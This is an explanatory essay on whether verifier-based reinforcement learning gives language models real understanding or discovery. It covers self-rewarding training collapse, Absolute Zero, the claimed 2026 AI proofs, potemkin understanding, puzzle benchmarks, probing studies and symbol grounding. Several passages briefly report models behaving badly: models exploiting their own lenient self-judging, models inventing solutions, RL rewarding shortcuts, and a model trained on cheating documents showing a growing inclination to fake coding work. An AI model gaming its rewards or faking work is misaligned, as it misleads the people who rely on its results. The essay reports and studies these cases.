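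Tuning the training did not help for long. Across five ways of rewarding confidence or agreement, nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable ones lasted only about 1,000 steps. The exception was very small training sets. The model remained stable for all 600 steps of the test when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. He and colleagues think a small set changes the model only locally. In one set of 32 problems, nearly all the majority answers were wrong at the start, yet training on it still raised the model's score on other mathematics tests. As with the random rewards, this improvement cannot have come from rewarding correct answers.

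He and colleagues also call this failure "model collapse", though it differs from the loss of rare subjects under retraining. They found that how long a base model takes to fail can indicate how much it will gain from ordinary RLVR with real answers. Among seven base models, the first to fail, after 34 steps, gained only 0.4 points on the 2024 AIME from ordinary RLVR, while the last, after 383 steps, gained 17 points. A model whose confidence is a good guide to correctness benefits most from a verifier, which is further evidence that RLVR depends heavily on the base model.

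### Problems that a program can check

A verifier breaks this circle because it checks answers independently of the model. It is especially useful where checking is much easier than solving. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 36 from 4, 7 and 8 may take several tries, but anyone can check that 4 × 7 + 8 = 36. If a model can also invent the puzzles, people don't need to supply them.

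Absolute Zero, a system that Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, works this way with short computer programs. One language model has two jobs. As the proposer, it writes a Python program and an input for it, starting from a single program that returns its input unchanged. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. The system discards programs that crash, contain forbidden operations or give different outputs on different runs. Each remaining program, with its input and output, can then supply a problem with a known answer.

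Suppose the program squares a whole number and adds the digits of the result. For 12 it computes 144 and returns 9. The model, now as the solver, may get one of three kinds of problem:

- Given the program and the input 12, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output 9, find an input that produces it. The answer 3 is as good as 12, because the interpreter returns 9 for both.
- Given a few pairs, such as 5 → 7 and 7 → 13, write a program that produces them. The system tests it on pairs that the solver has not seen, such as 11 → 4.

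The solver earns a reward for a right answer, as in ordinary RLVR. The proposer earns a reward for problems of suitable difficulty. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer receives 1 − s, except that it receives nothing when every attempt fails. With eight attempts, a problem solved twice earns the proposer 0.75 and one solved seven times earns 0.125. For a problem with a true success rate of p, the average reward is

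(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

which is highest at a success rate of about 26 per cent. As the solver improves, old problems become too easy to earn much, so the proposer has to write harder ones. The training signal therefore does not dry up in the way it does when a fixed collection of problems becomes too easy or is too hard from the start.

Zhao and colleagues report that this training, which used no human-written problems in that stage, raised a 7-billion-weight programming model's average score on standard tests of mathematics and programming by 10.2 points. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-weight model and 13.2 for a 14-billion-weight one. The experiment shows that a model can improve by training on problems it set itself, provided that something reliable marks the answers. It doesn't show that a model could teach itself programming from nothing, because all of these models came from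 the Qwen2.5 family and had already learned from a great deal of human-written code.

This loop teaches the model only the consequences of Python's rules, much as AlphaZero learned the consequences of the rules of chess. The model gets no new facts about the outside world, but it still learns something new when it guesses a program's output and then sees the true one.

In some cases the model can do the checking itself. He and colleagues trained two small models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, with a prompt that asked the model to judge its own solutions. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. Around step 200 the model began to exploit its own leniency and its verdicts became less accurate. They then recovered, though their accuracy settled only somewhat above 50 per cent, and the true success rate kept rising. The method worked best with models that already followed instructions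 well, and arithmetic is among the easiest things to check. Judging a legal argument or a theory of inflation may be nearly as hard as producing one.

### Sutton and LeCun on discovery

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the field of reinforcement learning, told a podcast that the turn to synthetic data was "a big mistake". Sequoia Capital's episode page, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, gives his reason as the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, whatever a system learns from a simulator is only an approximation, which it must keep correcting. The Next Web reports that Sutton also said nobody can produce synthetic data for other people's minds. In the same report, he objected that somebody has to decide what data to generate, which puts human judgement back into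 a process that he thinks should do without it.

The first objection is strong for robots, medicine and dealings with people. A simulated patient, for example, has only the reactions that its programmers thought of or that its training data contained. The objection is weak for mathematics and code, as The Next Web also notes, because there the simulator is exact. The Python interpreter actually runs the program, whereas a weather model only approximates the weather. Systems like Absolute Zero also weaken the second objection, since the model generates the problems, though people still chose Python, the three kinds of problem and the rule for difficulty.

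In June 2026 Sutton made a different argument in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a recorded talk for a meeting on AI in science and mathematics. He held that generative AI can be good or novel but never both at once. When a language model follows its training data, its output is good because people wrote good things, but when it departs from the data, it does so at random. Discovery, he argued, requires variation, evaluation and the retention of what works. A model that has learned only from examples produces variety but cannot evaluate it, so it loses any good new idea it produces.

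These are two different claims. The first, that no output is ever both good and new, is too strong. A model that gets each of 20 steps right some of the time will occasionally get them all right, and the resulting solution may be new. The model would have found it by chance, by sampling steps that its training data made likely. The second claim, that the model would not recognise the solution, is more plausible, and Sutton's account of discovery depends on it. Even this claim has exceptions, since the Countdown models started from pretraining alone and could judge their own answers well enough to improve. Supervised learning apparently gives a model some ability to evaluate answers, at least where checking is easy.

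Sutton doesn't direct the argument against models trained with a verifier, and quoting him to show that RLVR models cannot discover anything gets his view backwards. He said that some language models go beyond supervised learning, and listed AlphaGo, AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code among the systems that have found things both novel and good. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* likewise describes his target as "ordinary" generative AI, and leaves open how far combining generation with checking can extend beyond clearly testable tasks.

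Yann LeCun, who also has a Turing Award and helped to develop modern neural networks, makes a broader claim. In a 2025 podcast interview that Xataka, a Spanish technology site, quotes, he said that a language model may seem like a person with a doctorate at your side, but is a system with a huge memory and the ability to retrieve what it has stored, and does not invent new solutions. He made no exception for models trained with a verifier. In a conversation in *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that science instead needs a system that can predict how, say, a chemical compound behaves, and then use those predictions to search for changes that would give the compound a desired property.

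LeCun's proposal concerns fields where only laboratory experiments can show that a prediction is wrong. Mathematical results can be checked without experiments, and mathematics has been the hardest test of his criticism of language models.

### The proofs of 2026

At the start of the summer, AI systems were useful but erratic at research mathematics. The First Proof project, run by a group of mathematicians, gave ten research problems to publicly available systems and paid experts to grade the answers. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system solved six or seven. The systems were good at finding obscure references and at trying known techniques for far longer than a person would. In one case, a system carried out a strategy that the mathematicians who wrote the problem had considered but found too tedious. A basic language model tended to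 give up or invent a solution. The better systems used additional models to check its work and send it back to try again, an arrangement much like the one Sutton describes.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must remain smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the claimed answer as a vortex that shrinks and spins ever faster while its total energy remains finite.

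The first reports differed on whether there was a proof to check. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) described the claimed solution as an announcement on a press call. But OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated the same day, links to a written proof and to a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check that every step follows from earlier ones. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but that it still had to hold up to further scrutiny.

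A Lean check guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement. People must still confirm that this statement expresses the original question and, if they want to learn from the written proof, that the code matches it. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's code did not match its paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

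The result also allows an external force to act on the fluid, a condition that the headlines left out. The Clay Institute's official description contains four statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one of them would solve the problem. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, which say that a flow can break down and allow such a force if it is smooth. So the proof very probably settles the Millennium Problem as the institute worded it, but it leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an external force. The institute had not accepted the result when it was announced, and its rules require at least two years between publication and a prize. OpenAI has said that it won't claim the money.

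According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing roughly 130 billion tokens. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean. DeepSeek-R1 could have attempted 6 to 11 million AIME questions with that many tokens. People chose the problem, first tried about 100 agents on easier ones, and then decided to use a hundred times as many. The agents could run code and consult stored material from the internet, so they could draw on a long human literature on fluids.

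OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. That problem turned out to concern the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI acknowledged that the two had solved it first. The rumour may have helped OpenAI, because it is easier to commit to an approach after hearing that a similar one works. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that mathematicians had also been spreading rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and that the company denied all the allegations.

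On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Mint reports that they included a solution to the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on this problem for more than a decade. In August she had suggested to a colleague that AI might solve it one day, and he thought she was joking. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced results on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn, and on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on the speed of algorithms. It also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is one part of another Millennium Problem.

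On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, without the external force. The same day Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found while working with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected frequency. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper, and that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it the next day. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* adds that mathematicians disagree about the value of a proof that no person has read in full.

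| Result | Announced in 2026 | What others had checked by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an external force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean accepts the code; Hansen's team found that it differs from the paper but probably contains a solution |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI says that the others could contain errors |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension; disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | Both proofs are public, and experts had begun to study them |
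| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October | Nothing publicly; five physicists are deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof |
| Navier–Stokes, without an external force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | Nobody outside the team had checked it when they announced it |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | Independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checkers |

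The entries vary in strength, but the first and last are enough to refute the claim that systems built on language models can only retrieve solutions, because nobody had published a proof of either statement for a model to remember. LeCun could fairly reply that he was talking about a language model on its own, not thousands of copies with tools and a proof-checker. That reply would bring his position close to Sutton's. It would also make the complaint much narrower, because verifiers are part of the training under dispute, and developers can add them again when the model is in use. It is harder to say how much credit RLVR deserves, since the Navier–Stokes system relied on an enormous search as well as the training of each copy, and the Riemann proof involved a professional mathematician.

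### New theorems and new fields

Byrnes, who argued that language models owe most of their abilities to imitation, replies that in 200 years mathematicians went from having hardly any number theory to the Langlands program, a large set of connections between distant parts of the subject. He thinks AlphaZero built knowledge on that scale for its games, whereas RLVR only adjusts what people have already built.

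He proposes to tell the difference by how much study it takes to understand a result. A teenager needs years to understand advanced number theory because she lacks the concepts, but a mathematician can usually absorb a model's proof quickly, or find what she is missing in textbooks that people wrote. He was thinking mainly of a result on the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points, among a given number in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. He concedes that with some other results, such as one on the Jacobian conjecture, mathematicians were still puzzled by how the model had found the answer.

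This is a very demanding standard for intelligence. Thousands of people built number theory, and most professional mathematicians never start a new field. A model that proves hard theorems with existing concepts does what nearly all of them do, so Byrnes's reply cannot show that it lacks something they have. He intends the reply as a claim about where the knowledge came from, and it works better that way. It also bears on what models will be able to do later, because a system that only extends existing ideas might slow down once it has exhausted them.

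By his own test, the autumn's results are harder to classify than the earlier ones. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London in October complained that AI laboratories had flooded the field with almost impenetrable papers. The proofs may be hard to follow because they contain unfamiliar ideas, or because they are long and badly explained. Seventeen million lines of Lean would exhaust anyone, whether or not they contained a new concept.

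The Riemann hypothesis is a particularly good test case because a leading mathematician had said beforehand what a proof would require. In March 2026 Terence Tao said that people prize such problems partly because solving them should take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. If he was right, the proof contains at least one of these, and a new connection would fit Byrnes's picture much better than a new type of mathematics. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Other mathematicians are still checking that draft. If both proofs are correct and rest on the same central idea, it would be hard to argue that only the human proof involved invention.

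Even so, RLVR may be better at proving theorems than at founding fields, because a program can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a definition is worth making. In Absolute Zero, the proposer earns the same reward for a program that scrambles digits pointlessly as for one that reveals a pattern in the primes, as long as both are equally hard for the solver. A good concept might still earn a reward indirectly. If it makes a dozen difficult theorems easy to prove, a system that finds it will pass more checks than one that doesn't, but only if the system retains the concept and reuses it on later problems.

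Mathematicians could look for this in what OpenAI has already released, since the 722 manuscripts cover many problems and the Lean code records which earlier results each proof uses. If definitions that the model introduced for one problem shorten its proofs of others, or if people adopt them for their own problems, the model has begun to do what Byrnes says it cannot. But if every proof uses only the existing literature and constructions that nobody needs again, Byrnes is right about this generation of models, even if the theorems they prove are famous.

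## Tests for understanding in behaviour and inside the network

A proof that passes a proof-checker is correct whether or not its author understands mathematics. Many people would still hesitate to say that a model understands what it has proved, but they mean different things by "understanding". Some mean reliable use, such as being able to work with fractions one has never seen. Others require an internal model that matches the structure of the subject, as a taxi driver's mental map matches the streets of a city. Still others mean something that no performance could guarantee.

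Specialists disagree about whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that it could.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the book's rules for matching the shapes of the characters and sends back fluent answers, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer does only what the man does, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

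The best-known response, the systems reply, accepts that the man does not understand Chinese. It holds that he is only one component, like a single region of a brain, and that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rule book and notes. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply deny that this follows. If asked in English whether he understands Chinese, the man would say no, but his answer is evidence only about the part of him that speaks English.

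The systems reply shows that the man's lack of understanding doesn't prove that the system lacks it, but it gives no reason to think that the system understands. Intuitions about the room may also be a poor guide, because a rule book that could answer any question would be far more complicated than anything a person can picture.

Searle assumes that the answers are perfect, so his argument concerns understanding beyond performance. It also applies to every program. If it is sound, base models and RLVR models both lack understanding, but this need not cause either to make more mistakes. His conclusion would be the same even if the rule book contained a flawless model of its subject. Experiments can test for reliable use and for internal models, but they can't settle this dispute.

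### Defining a concept and misapplying it

School exams work because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the middle line should have 7, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example or statement as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every interpretation a person might hold,

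if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly has therefore understood the concept. A language model might answer them correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong, because its errors need not follow human patterns. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only façades.

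Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example, and about as often when asked to edit one. When asked whether a given example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. (The published figure is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.) GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

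Defining a concept might be too easy a test, so the team also required models to correctly answer several questions about using it. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further questions.

A more serious weakness is that the study did not give the same tasks to people. Whether an error counts as a potemkin depends on what a person who passed the exam would do, and Mancoridis and colleagues judged this from examples. Some of the failures do look inhuman, but many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet could not write one in regular iambic pentameter.

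In an automated version of the test, a model answered a question, invented related ones, answered those too and then marked its own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly said that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong. The researchers count this as a failure of understanding, because anyone who understood cousins would have accepted the answer. The model could also have miscounted the generations, as people sometimes do.

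The study tested only models from early 2025 or before. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the finding in 2026 but give no figures for newer models. The study shows that a model can pass a human exam on a concept and still misapply the concept, but not how often the leading models of late 2026 do so.

### Puzzles with thousands of moves

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models on puzzles that can be made larger step by step while the rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers compared standard models, such as DeepSeek-V3, with counterparts trained through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1.

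On small puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models while writing less. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the reasoning models only delay a collapse that reflects a fundamental limitation.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, disputes this conclusion. It argues that the test confused reasoning with typing, because a model had to write out every move and could run out of space. A Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. The table assumes ten tokens per move and a solver that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time:

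| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | less than 1 in 10^14 |

A solver who knows the method perfectly but slips once in a thousand moves would go from near-certain success with 5 disks to near-certain failure with 12. A sudden collapse is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached the limit of its understanding. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (its expression under particular conditions), and van Duijn and colleagues apply this distinction to language models.

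The length of a solution is also a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but little thought once a player knows the rule, while a short river-crossing puzzle may require a long search. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple study had no solution, so a score of zero on them doesn't measure reasoning. A model that noticed they were impossible would have received no credit for it.

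The failures still matter despite this criticism, because a system that loses track during a long procedure is less useful, whatever it understands. But a thoughtful person who faced 32,767 moves would probably explain the rule or write a program. The puzzles are therefore better evidence of a limit on unaided execution than of a lack of understanding.

Both papers appeared in June 2025, so neither tested later models. Models have since written far more on a single problem. The copies that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem averaged about 13 million tokens each. A retest would be more informative if it followed the advice in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* to check first that every puzzle has a solution, and to accept different kinds of answer, such as a program that generates the moves.

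### A board and a street map inside a network

A right answer can come from memory, a rough rule of thumb or an accurate internal model, and behaviour alone often doesn't show which one produced it. Researchers therefore also look inside the network. In a probing experiment, they record the network's activity at some layer as a list of numbers, h, and train a small classifier to predict a property from it. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w · h + b, where the list of weights w and the number b are learned in training, and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive.

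A successful probe shows that the information is present in h. But a complicated probe may itself compute the property, and the network may never use the information. To test whether it does, researchers can intervene by changing h to encode something different, then check whether the network's output changes accordingly.

In the classic case, Othello-GPT (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave it only sequences of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still recover the position of every piece from the network's activity. When the researchers changed a piece in this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the changed board.

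Their probes were complicated enough that they might have worked out the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues removed this doubt by showing that linear probes also work if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The network had learned to represent the board from the point of view of the player who moves next. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the variables inside a model may not be the ones researchers expect.

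A 2024 study by Keyon Vafa, who later co-wrote the potemkin paper, and his colleagues gave a less flattering result. They trained networks on taxi rides in Manhattan, and the networks predicted the next turn almost perfectly. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by these predictions, it contained impossible streets and flyovers. Performance collapsed when the networks faced unlikely but valid detours.

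The two results are compatible because the training data differed. Vafa's team found that a network trained on random Othello games passed their tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games failed. Random play reaches a wide range of positions, but champions, like taxi drivers, keep to a small, sensible part of what is possible. A network that has seen only sensible routes can predict them using many local rules that do not fit together into one map. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues found something similar with planetary orbits. Their models predicted the paths accurately, but the force laws implied by those predictions did not carry over to new physics problems as Newton's law does.

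These specialised networks learned by prediction, so they show what imitation can and cannot produce, not what RLVR adds. Practice could in principle help with coverage, because a model that makes its own attempts also takes wrong turns that no taxi driver would. But a model that always gets lost after a detour never earns a reward on those routes, so it will not learn the missing streets this way.

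### Unspoken steps in Claude

By 2026 researchers could run such interventions on large commercial models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for ideas that Anthropic's Claude models use without writing them down. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. It answered 8 without mentioning a spider, and the researchers wanted to know whether it had still used the idea of one.

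They measured how a small change in the network's activity at a given layer affects the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. For activity h, the formula

softmax(W · norm(J h))

then gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, where norm rescales the numbers and W is the table the model normally uses to turn its final activity into scores for tokens. High scores go to words that h tends to make the model say, now or later. The average over many texts picks out ideas the model could put into words if the occasion arose, even if it does not mention them in the current answer.

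"Spider" scored highly in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction in the activity that stands for "spider" for the one that stands for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as intended in 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animal worked at earlier layers than swapping the number did. This suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the answer, and that the direction for "spider" did not already contain the number 8.

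A person can also use an idea they understand for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the idea of France for that of China inside a model as it answered questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across a wider set of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred where the method had found little trace of the original idea, so the model may represent those ideas in a form that no single word captures.

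The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest directions of this kind at each token. With the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, yet the model still answered multiple-choice questions and judged the tone of a text about as well as before. On the GSM8K word problems, suppression did much less harm when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. A chain of thought apparently lets the model write down what it would otherwise have to hold in its internal activity. A test of that internal activity alone could therefore underrate a model that RLVR has trained to write long solutions.

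The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which a small set of contents becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face site, also says the work does not show whether it does. The experiments are relevant to understanding in the sense of having an internal model, and they are good evidence that Claude reaches some answers through the right intermediate idea.

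They reveal less about how the ideas fit together, because the method produces only a list of words. The list "spider, legs, eight" could stand for a spider with eight legs or for eight spiders with legs. Some lists make no sense to the researchers. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude, whose weights are not public, although *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses from invited experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, but their comments are not a substitute for independent replication.

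### What a reward for the final answer favours

When a shortcut is enough to pass, RLVR may reward it even more than understanding, because the shortcut leaves less room for mistakes. If understanding generalizes, RLVR might still favour it across different kinds of problem, because a shortcut works only on the kind it suits.

Suppose a shortcut solves 95 per cent of familiar problems but only 5 per cent of unfamiliar ones. A general method takes more steps, so it sometimes slips, and it solves 85 per cent of both. If a is the share of unfamiliar problems in the training set, the average rewards are

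shortcut: 0.95(1 − a) + 0.05a = 0.95 − 0.90a

general method: 0.85

The general method earns more reward only if a is above 0.10/0.90, or about 11 per cent. With GRPO the threshold is higher, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences on problems that nearly every attempt gets right. If the attempts are split evenly between the two methods, unfamiliar problems must make up about 17 per cent of the set before the updates favour the general method overall.

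The same reward can favour guessing or deriving the answer, depending on the problems. This fits Pang and Wang's result with digit puzzles, where adding problems that guessing could not solve made the model derive its answers more often. A capable model might also learn to tell the two kinds of problem apart and use the better method for each. That would earn the most reward, and the model would appear to understand until it was given an unfamiliar problem that resembled a familiar one.

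What a model can do before reinforcement learning also matters. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the Llama models memorised their training problems and generalised less than the Qwen models, even though they produced more varied solutions throughout training. How often a model's reasoning supported its answers before reinforcement learning began was what predicted success. Generalisation also varied by subject within a model family. On puzzles about graphs, which are rare in pretraining text, Qwen did worse on new problems once half of the answer key was wrong, although in mathematics it had tolerated far more errors.

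RLVR therefore seems to favour understanding when the model already reasons soundly some of the time and shortcuts lead to wrong answers on the problems, two conditions that the reward itself does not create.

### Models before and after RLVR

The potemkin study happens to include DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which grew from the same base model. The table converts the published figures into plain error rates, in per cent:

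| Type of error | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudges whether an example fits a concept | 28.5 | 23.5 |
| Produces a wrong example | 38 | 39 |
| Edits an example wrongly | 36 | 52 |
| Misjudges an example it produced itself | 6.5 | 2 |
| Marks its own answers inconsistently | 19 | 25 |

R1 contradicted itself less often about its own examples, but it was worse at editing and at marking its own answers. The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. A model with better understanding should improve on all of these tasks, and R1 did not, despite its large gains in mathematics. But the comparison is rough, because R1's training also included fine-tuning on examples, and V3 had its own training after the shared base model.

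Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely one. Someone who understands the code should do about equally well on both. Reasoning models later did much better, but the habits they learned in pretraining had only weakened, and their accuracy still depended on how likely the message was.

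There is even less comparative evidence from inside the network. Gurnee and colleagues gave a finished Claude model and its base model a message from someone whose pain had gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. In the finished model, words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" scored highly while it was still reading the message. In the base model, the top words were about pain and feeling. But the finished model had been through every later stage of training, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison which stage made the difference.

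They came closer with a model that other researchers had taught about cheating on programming tasks and then trained by reinforcement learning in real coding environments. After the model had studied documents about cheating, words such as "fake" and "secretly" already scored highly when it began an ordinary task, and reinforcement learning raised their scores further. This is a true before-and-after comparison for one stage of training, but it measures an inclination to deceive, not a grasp of programming. Venhoff and colleagues compared when models use different kinds of reasoning step, which doesn't show whether a model represents its subject correctly.

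None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLVR on understanding. To do that, researchers could train copies of one open base model on the same problems, some with RLVR, some by imitating written solutions and some with random rewards. They could then give every copy and a group of people the same concept tests, and swap unspoken intermediate ideas inside the copies, such as the spider and the ant. If RLVR promotes understanding, the copies trained with it should do better on altered problems, and swapping an intermediate idea should change their answers more reliably than before training. If it promotes shortcuts, accuracy should rise mainly on problems like those in training, and swaps should change the answers to those problems less often, because the model would reach them without the intermediate idea.

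## Whether meaning and common sense need contact with the physical world

A model trained only on text has been given many descriptions of cups but has had no physical contact with one. Some philosophers and linguists conclude that its word "cup" isn't about cups, however sensibly the model uses it. Yann LeCun makes a different objection, that text contains too little information about the physical world for a model to acquire common sense from it. The first objection could be true even of a model that never made a mistake, but LeCun's predicts mistakes, so experiments with video and robots can provide evidence for or against it.

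### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might just manage it, as cryptologists have with ancient scripts, because they know a language and the world it describes. A person with no first language would go from one meaningless string to the next for ever. The argument runs as follows:

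1. A symbol system combines symbols by rules that depend only on their shapes.
2. Such rules relate symbols to other symbols, and no number of these relations settles what any symbol is about.
3. A person's thoughts are about things, whether or not anyone else interprets them.

Thinking therefore cannot consist only of manipulating symbols. The argument is related to Searle's Chinese room, but Harnad asked how symbols could have meaning of their own and thought the problem could be solved. In his proposal, a system first copies what reaches its senses, such as the many shapes a horse casts on the retina. It then learns which features separate horses from everything else, and the word "horse" names whatever has those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" have meaning in this way, the system can learn "zebra" from a description alone.

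Only a few words may need to be grounded in this way. When Harnad and others later analysed dictionaries as networks of definitions, they found that about 1 per cent of the words were enough to define all the rest. So even if Harnad is right, a model may need only a little contact with the world, provided it is the right kind.

Harnad was criticising programs with hand-written rules, and he hoped that neural networks would link symbols to the senses. A language model is a neural network, but it receives only text. It represents words as vectors (lists of numbers), which are less arbitrary than symbols because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this does not remove the difficulty, since the model still relates numbers only to other numbers, as the older programs related symbols only to other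 symbols.

The second premise is the weakest, because a rich enough pattern of relations can narrow down what its parts stand for. Anyone with an atlas could identify fifty unnamed cities from the distances between them. Harnad can reply that the model has only the distances, with no atlas to compare them to.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a language model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much it reads. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers could intend to communicate with them, so understanding an expression means recovering the speaker's intent. Their first premise is that these intents lie outside language. A request to open a window, for example, concerns an actual window. The second premise is that a language model trains only on form, the marks on the page. The third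 is that form alone contains too little information to recover the relation between expressions and intents.

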